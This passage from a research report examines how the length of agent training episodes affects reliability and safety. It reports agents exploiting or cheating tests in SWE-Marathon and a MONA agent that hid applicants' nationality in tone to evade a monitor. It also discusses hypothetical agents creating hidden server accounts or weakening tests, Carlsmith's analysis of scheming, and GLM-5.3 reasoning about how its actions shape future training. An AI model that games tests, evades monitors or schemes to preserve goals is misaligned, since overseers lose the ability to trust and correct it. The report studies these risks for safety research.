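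The finding that the best models have the most "meltdowns" is also doubtful. The detector flags a rise in the variety of tools an agent uses over five calls, measured as entropy. Any five calls that include four different tools exceed its threshold. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could count as melting down, while one that keeps repeating the same failed command would not.

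Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But if a task has four parts that all have to succeed, 92.9% per part gives only 74% overall. Splitting helps if something checks each part and the agent can retry the ones that fail. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, the overall success rate would be 98%.

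### Projects that take agents hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on runs longer than most published training episodes. Its 20 projects include writing a C compiler and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. Experts estimated that each project would take a person 40 to 400 hours. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project, and did not know their time limit. Thirteen combinations of model and harness each attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs.

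The average run used 27.2 million cumulative tokens and the longest used 877 million. Models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, or roughly 148,000 per run. That is less than four times what MACO-RL's agent wrote in an average software episode late in training, so the cumulative count greatly overstates the difference in length.

No combination of model and agent succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. Vaughan (2026) reports a best score of about 29%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, while Desai gives 26% in *SWE-Marathon*, a talk about the benchmark. Vaughan also reports that Kimi K3 had reached 42% by July, but the benchmark also has a version 1.1, so the scores may not be comparable.

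Strict scoring explains some of the failures. One project requires the agent to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, and pass all of the roughly 3,600 tests. The compounding formula applies to tests as well as steps. If an agent had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 3,600 only 2.7% of the time.

Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failures by main cause, using GPT-5.5 to read the records. In 41.6%, the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31.4% it ran out of time. It tried to cheat in 15.4%, quit too early in 7.6% and checked its work poorly in 4.0%. Judging by the records, better testing could have exposed the problem before submission in all but two cases. Many agents therefore had a chance to recover but didn't notice the problem.

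Desai and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same project. The fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. This doesn't show that length caused the failures, because agents that are stuck also use more tokens.

The same problem affects the results on compaction. One harness summarized the history in 71 scored runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. If the 71 runs had also had an 8.9% chance of success each, the chance of all of them failing would be about one in 700. The summaries may have done harm, but an agent that is making no progress is also more likely to fill its context and need a summary.

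Agents also repeated themselves a lot in long runs, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% for runs with the shortest streaks of identical calls to 3.2% for those with the longest. In Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Some of what looks like a model's weakness on long runs may therefore be a problem with its harness.

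Agents attempted to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of runs, and submitted work containing such an exploit in 10.2%. The benchmark's checks caught every exploit that Desai and colleagues identified, so none of these earned a reward. Exploits that left no trace would be missing from these figures. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26.0% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures don't show whether long runs make cheating more likely without the same agents' rates on short tasks for comparison.

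Newer benchmarks allow even more time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each and gives scores from 0 to 100% instead of pass or fail. Partial scores could help locate where progress stops if they are recorded during the run as well as at the end.

### Training on different lengths

The best evidence on tool-using agents comes from the study of command-line agents mentioned earlier, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. It trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's recorded runs, keeping only the first 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens of each run. It used the same set of runs and the same test for all four versions, with eight attempts per task.

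| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after recovering from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Raising the training cutoff from 4K to 12K increased the number of successful attempts by 42%. This is consistent with agents needing to see the later parts of runs in training. But a longer cutoff also gives the model more text to learn from, which alone could explain much of the gain. The study did not test this by training on the same amount of text from more runs at the shorter cutoff.

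Recoveries from errors made up 78% of the agent's successes at 4K and 74% at 12K. That share should have grown if longer training mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, so these figures also give little support to the idea that longer training especially helps in the late parts of a run.

Going from 12K to 16K brought no further gain, but performance at 16K could still improve. When the model trained first on short openings and then only on the later parts it already found most likely, successes at 16K rose from 110 to 126. With half of the long data, it still reached 122. The choice of late examples mattered at least as much as how far they extended.

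Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, used reinforcement learning, but on math problems solved without tools. Their method compares each attempt with a reference solution and rewards the model for reaching intermediate results. If the model reaches a later result by another route, it also gets credit for the earlier ones it skipped.

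Researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it almost never solved, limiting one to 4K tokens per attempt and the other to 8K. They then tested both with 16K tokens. The table shows how often one attempt succeeded, followed by how often at least one of eight did.

| Training method | Trained at 4K | Trained at 8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.4%, 2.3% | 0.4%, 2.3% |
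| Progress rewards without credit for skipped results | 2.1%, 9.3% | 4.1%, 11.7% |
| Full method | 3.5%, 14.8% | 3.9%, 12.5% |

The model scored 0.4% and 2.3% before training, so ordinary GRPO did not improve it here. The effect of training on longer attempts depended on the reward. With the full method, training on attempts a quarter of the test length worked about as well as training on attempts half the test length. Without credit for skipped results, training on the longer attempts gave better results on both measures.

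Fu and colleagues noticed that the version trained at 8K often guessed an answer and stopped early. They suggest that the model could only just solve a problem within 8K tokens, so training favored attempts that finished quickly. At 4K, the model never solved a problem within the limit and could earn rewards only for partial progress, so training gave it no incentive to finish. If this is right, a somewhat longer training limit can make a model worse at using extra length. They expect the pressure to finish quickly to disappear once the limit is long enough for the model to finish comfortably.

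Ordinary GRPO does work on easier problems, and its benefits there extended past the training limit. A model trained at 8K and tested at 16K improved from 51.0% to 56.0% on a 2025 math competition. No version was trained at 16K for comparison, so it is unclear whether training at the longer limit would have helped more.

KLong and the agent built by Golubev and colleagues also improved when their training limits rose, but this is weaker evidence because other things changed at the same time.

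### What a break at the trained length would look like

A break would be a sudden rise in the error rate near the training limit. Suppose one version of an agent is trained on episodes of up to 100 steps and another on episodes of up to 200. Each makes a fatal error on 0.1% of steps up to its training limit and on 1% of steps after it. The table compares their success rates with those of an agent whose error rate never changes.

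| Length of run | No break | Trained to 100 steps | Trained to 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 steps | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 steps | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 steps | 82% | 33% | 82% |
| 400 steps | 67% | 4% | 11% |

If raising the training limit from 100 steps to 200 moved a sharp drop in performance from 100 steps to 200, with the same test and about the same amount of training data, that would be convincing evidence that the limit causes the drop. A sharp drop in one version wouldn't be enough, because the context window might fill up at that point, the harness might start summarizing, or the task might have a difficult part there. Causes like these could also explain the sharp drops in Mittal's data.

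Finding a large break of this kind would take only a few dozen runs per version at each length, but a small one would take many more. If the per-step error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12% after step 100, success at 200 steps would fall from 81.9% to 80.2%. An experiment would need about 9,000 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The training limit could also affect when an agent stops rather than how many mistakes it makes. Run lengths would then cluster just below the limit, and the cluster would move when the limit changed. Fu and colleagues saw agents guess early, and the 4K command-line agents quit early. Both behaviors resemble this pattern, but neither study shows that the stopping point moves with the training limit.

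None of these experiments measured error rates on both sides of several training limits, so they can't rule out a break in tool-using agents. KLong has versions trained with limits of two, four and six hours. Running all three on the same tasks for up to 12 hours, and scoring the work every half hour, would show whether each version starts to do worse at a different time.

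## What short training episodes mean for an agent's goals

Reinforcement learning can only score what happens before an episode ends. Training on one-hour episodes therefore doesn't directly penalize an agent for damage that appears three days later, which is a reason to make episodes longer. But short episodes also avoid directly rewarding plans that take three days to succeed, which is a reason to keep them. The arguments for longer and shorter episodes are supported mostly by reasoning and by experiments in small artificial environments.

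### Harm that appears after the score

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. The test fails because a shared function sometimes returns dates in the wrong format. The agent can repair the function in 45 turns, or spend 25 turns correcting the format only in the place the test checks. Either way, the test passes and the episode ends. In deployment, however, the project continues. Three days later, another session builds a billing feature on the unrepaired function, gets dates in the wrong format and adds its own workaround.

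Under plain pass/fail scoring, the shortcut and the repair both get a reward of 1. Under Golubev and colleagues' length penalty with an 80-turn limit, the shortcut gets 0.79 and the repair 0.50, so training would favor the shortcut. The penalty would also discourage anything else that uses turns now and helps only later, such as leaving a warning for the next session.

Agents may still do these things, because they learned from text by programmers who care about maintenance. Developers can also have another model review the code and mark down shortcuts before the episode ends, but the reviewer has to predict the harm from the code alone. If the later session is part of the same episode, as it can be in training across compactions, the final score can reflect the damage itself.

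An agent may understand the harm an action would cause and still ignore it. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between whether a model can explain an action's consequences and whether that knowledge affects its choice when it acts. After a long struggle with an obstacle, a model may give later consequences little weight. According to the post, recent incidents offer some evidence of this.

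### The case for short episodes

Suppose an agent fixing a bug also wants to have access to a server next week, and spends ten turns creating a hidden account. In a one-hour episode, the account adds nothing to the agent's reward, and losing those turns may make it fail the task. An agent that cares only about fixing the bug will do at least as well, so training doesn't directly favor agents that also want access next week.

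*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, meaning that it cares about consequences that come later than the ones training directly pressures it to care about. A model with a within-episode goal does not care what happens after the episode.

Carlsmith's main reason to doubt that models will develop goals extending beyond the episode is that training never directly rewards such goals, and it penalizes them whenever they hurt performance within the episode. He imagines a model with five minutes to solve a math problem. If it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a low score, even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely.

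Developers can add to this pressure, for example by offering a model that collects gold coins a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode, and training against the second choice. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that does might take the coins now to hide its longer-term goal.

In 2023, Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of about 25% for the chance that a model trained with standard methods on varied, long-horizon tasks would scheme. The estimate assumes the model is goal-directed, somewhat above human level, and understands its situation. He suggested that training on shorter-horizon tasks might be one fairly simple way to reduce the risk, but he didn't estimate by how much.

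### Where an episode really ends

The argument for short episodes depends on knowing how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. Carlsmith calls this period the incentivized episode. It can be longer than the intuitive episode, which is the natural unit that developers score, such as a game of chess or a conversation. But it can't extend beyond the training run, because nothing that happens after training can affect the weights.

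In a 2020 test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training only rewards planning within a day, the agent should learn to take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, did. But some agents trained with Q-learning gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Q-learning tracks the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives points also usually receives them, so giving can look like the better action even though it never increases that day's reward.

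Policy gradients don't seem to push a model to sacrifice reward in one episode for more in a later one, which is reassuring because most of the agents in this report are trained this way. However, Carlsmith also warns about outer loops of selection. If a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best at the end, this creates some pressure to sacrifice early scores for later ones. He expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary weight updates.

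With compaction, the incentivized episode can extend beyond one context window. If an episode spans four windows and is scored only at the end, the incentivized episode covers all four, however short each one is.

### Why goals might outlast the episode anyway

Training can produce a goal that it never specifically rewarded. "Get gold coins" and "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" earn the same score if the agent never has to choose between coins now and coins later. Carlsmith thinks the goal without a time limit may be more natural to learn. Evolution is a rough precedent. It never selected people for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about such effects.

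Agents also may not measure time in hours. A model trained to finish errands within 100 clicks could learn to use fewer clicks without learning that next week doesn't matter. Likewise, a 150-turn limit on the coding agents described earlier restricts how long they work, but not how long they should care about the effects of their work.

A long-term goal might also emerge when a model tries to make sense of a jumble of habits and impulses. Carlsmith is wary of this story, noting that people who reflect on their goals often still choose short-term ones.

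The most worrying route to a long-term goal starts with a model that already understands its training. If it had such a goal, it would have a reason to score well now, to avoid modification and pursue the goal later. Training might therefore push the model toward a long-term goal because having one could raise its scores. But training changes a model in small steps, and each step would have to raise the scores. Making a model curious about the next eleven minutes instead of the next ten probably wouldn't turn it into a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach are often wrong.

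Developers may also want goals that extend beyond the episode. A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year for each score, but it can reward actions that an evaluator expects to be profitable. The agent then learns to plan for the whole year, even though each episode is short. Since the evaluator judges actions before their results are known, it may reward a somewhat different long-term goal from the one the company intended.

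### MONA

A short reward horizon can be a deliberate safety measure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is good if it leads to high rewards over the rest of the episode. Training pushes the agent to choose each action aₜ so as to maximize

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace everything after the first term with an overseer's approval:

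rₜ + approvalₜ

In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer judges how useful an action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It has no incentive to set up something now that will produce a high reward later for reasons the overseer missed.

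The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built three environments where cheating takes more than one step. They gave both training methods the same rewards and changed only how far back later rewards were credited to earlier actions.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for the share of those tests that its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

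In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as the cash flow allowed, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

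These two environments have only two steps. The third is a grid in which an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can score with both boxes if it uses one to block the camera. Scoring with the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, but training reinforces this only if it counts rewards that far ahead.

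Farquhar and colleagues varied the reward horizon in only one of the three, the grid. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but they also tended to improve its performance, especially when the approval was unreliable. With noisy approval, an agent looking one step ahead could fail the task altogether, while one looking somewhat further ahead could do it honestly. This is direct evidence that a longer reward horizon can lead an agent to learn to cheat, though the agent tested was very simple.

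### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't recognize that it's good. The paper's example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They expect it to become useful when agents can cheat in ways people can't detect.

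It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore need steps small enough to judge reliably. On a 2,000-turn project, judging every turn would take 2,000 decisions instead of one run of the tests, and many turns make sense only to someone who has followed the project.

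The overseer can't save effort by checking outcomes. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA removes a training incentive to pursue plans across many steps, but a model might still pursue them if it learned long-term goals from pretraining text or from training that shaped its character.

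### Longer episodes have opposite effects

Episode length and reward horizon are separate settings. A developer could run 2,000-turn episodes and still train each action only on immediate reward and approval. The agent would then practice in the messy late states that short training never reaches, but it would not be rewarded for plans that span the whole run. Discounting also shortens the reward horizon, though less sharply. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

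In most of the agent training described earlier, however, one final score applies to the whole attempt, so lengthening the episode extends the reward horizon by the same amount. Suppose a developer goes from one-hour to one-day episodes, so that the repair of the date function and the billing feature fall within the same episode. The shortcut now causes a failure in the afternoon that lowers the score, so training discourages the shortcut. But an agent could also weaken a test in the morning so that faulty code passes in the afternoon, and training would now reward that.

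Which of these effects dominates depends largely on how well the final score reflects the work. A longer episode gives careful people who inspect the finished project more real consequences to judge, but if the score comes from tests that the agent can edit, the agent has more time to edit them.

Carlsmith extends the point to month-long episodes. A model that cares only about reward within the episode could gain from helping to seize control of the reward process if the effort paid off within the month. Such a model is not a schemer by his definition, but it could act much like one. Training would still penalize a model for giving up reward within the month in exchange for influence years later. But he thinks long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and planning for distant consequences. He describes part of this view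 as a hazy intuition.

Narrowing the gap between training and deployment lengths can therefore help or harm safety, depending partly on the method. Longer training episodes make late states more familiar to the agent, and they also reward longer plans if the agent gets a single final score rather than step-by-step approval. Splitting deployed work into short sessions narrows the gap without changing the reward horizon, but each session can still leave problems for the next.

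Much of the work people want from agents may not require long-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a plan to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. An AI that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could still help with the plan, if people can recognize good suggestions they couldn't have come up with. He argues that much AI safety research, such as short experiments and finding bugs in code, could work this way.

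### Reasoning about future training in GLM-5.3

By 2026 there was evidence that a current model sometimes considers effects beyond the end of the episode. In transcripts from Apollo Research's standard behavioral tests, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding how to act. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the behavior.

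Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals unchanged, and act on them after release.

The model reasoned about how a weight update would affect a later model, an effect that by definition comes after the episode. This counts against any simple claim that finite episodes keep a model's attention within them. It is weaker evidence that the model has a stable goal that extends beyond the episode, because a model can mention a consequence without caring about it in general, and this reasoning appeared only occasionally.

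We also can't tell from this finding whether short episodes cause or prevent such reasoning, because Højmark and Newman didn't compare versions trained on different lengths. It's also unclear whether GLM-5.3 was trained on short episodes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's developer scaled up GLM-5.2's training method, including the splitting of long attempts, so GLM-5.3's training attempts may have been very long.

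Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about later updates grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming (reasoning about how one is being tested or graded) during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a habit of thinking about the current score developed into thinking about later updates. OpenAI found so much metagaming in one of its own models, late in capabilities-focused training, that in some scenarios it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

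Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run without safety training. Researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Both studies varied the amount of training but not the length of the episodes.

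### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in training without earning any reward itself, which bears on both the shortcut and the hidden account. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the attempt's reward, and w̄ is the average reward. The trait spreads if attempts that show it tend to score higher, for whatever reason.

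Suppose half of an agent's attempts to fix a bug leave a note for the next session. If careful attempts are more likely both to leave notes and to fix the bug, attempts with notes might pass 60% of the time and the others 50%. If training selects attempts in proportion to reward, the share with notes would then rise from 50% to 54.5%, even though no later session used one. If writing notes instead used up turns and lowered their pass rate to 45%, the share would fall to 47.4%.

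*Trait Hitchhiking* tests the equation on a small artificial model trained with GRPO, using the same reward function throughout. The reward function did not include the trait, but the trait rose when it was correlated with the quality that earned reward and fell when the correlation was negative. The equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in none of the model's actions could not spread or fade. Likewise, direct selection cannot spread or reduce habits that appear only beyond the episode limit.

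Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 3, 2026) sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations for bad traits. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start.

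Both predictions concern variety, which longer episodes could either reduce or increase. A developer who switches from one-hour to one-day episodes can run only a twenty-fourth as many with the same computation. If that means fewer kinds of task, it should weaken the advantage of general strategies such as reward-seeking. But a day-long project may include coding, testing, research and messages to other people, and an agent that learns what earns reward across all of them would have learned a general strategy from a single task.
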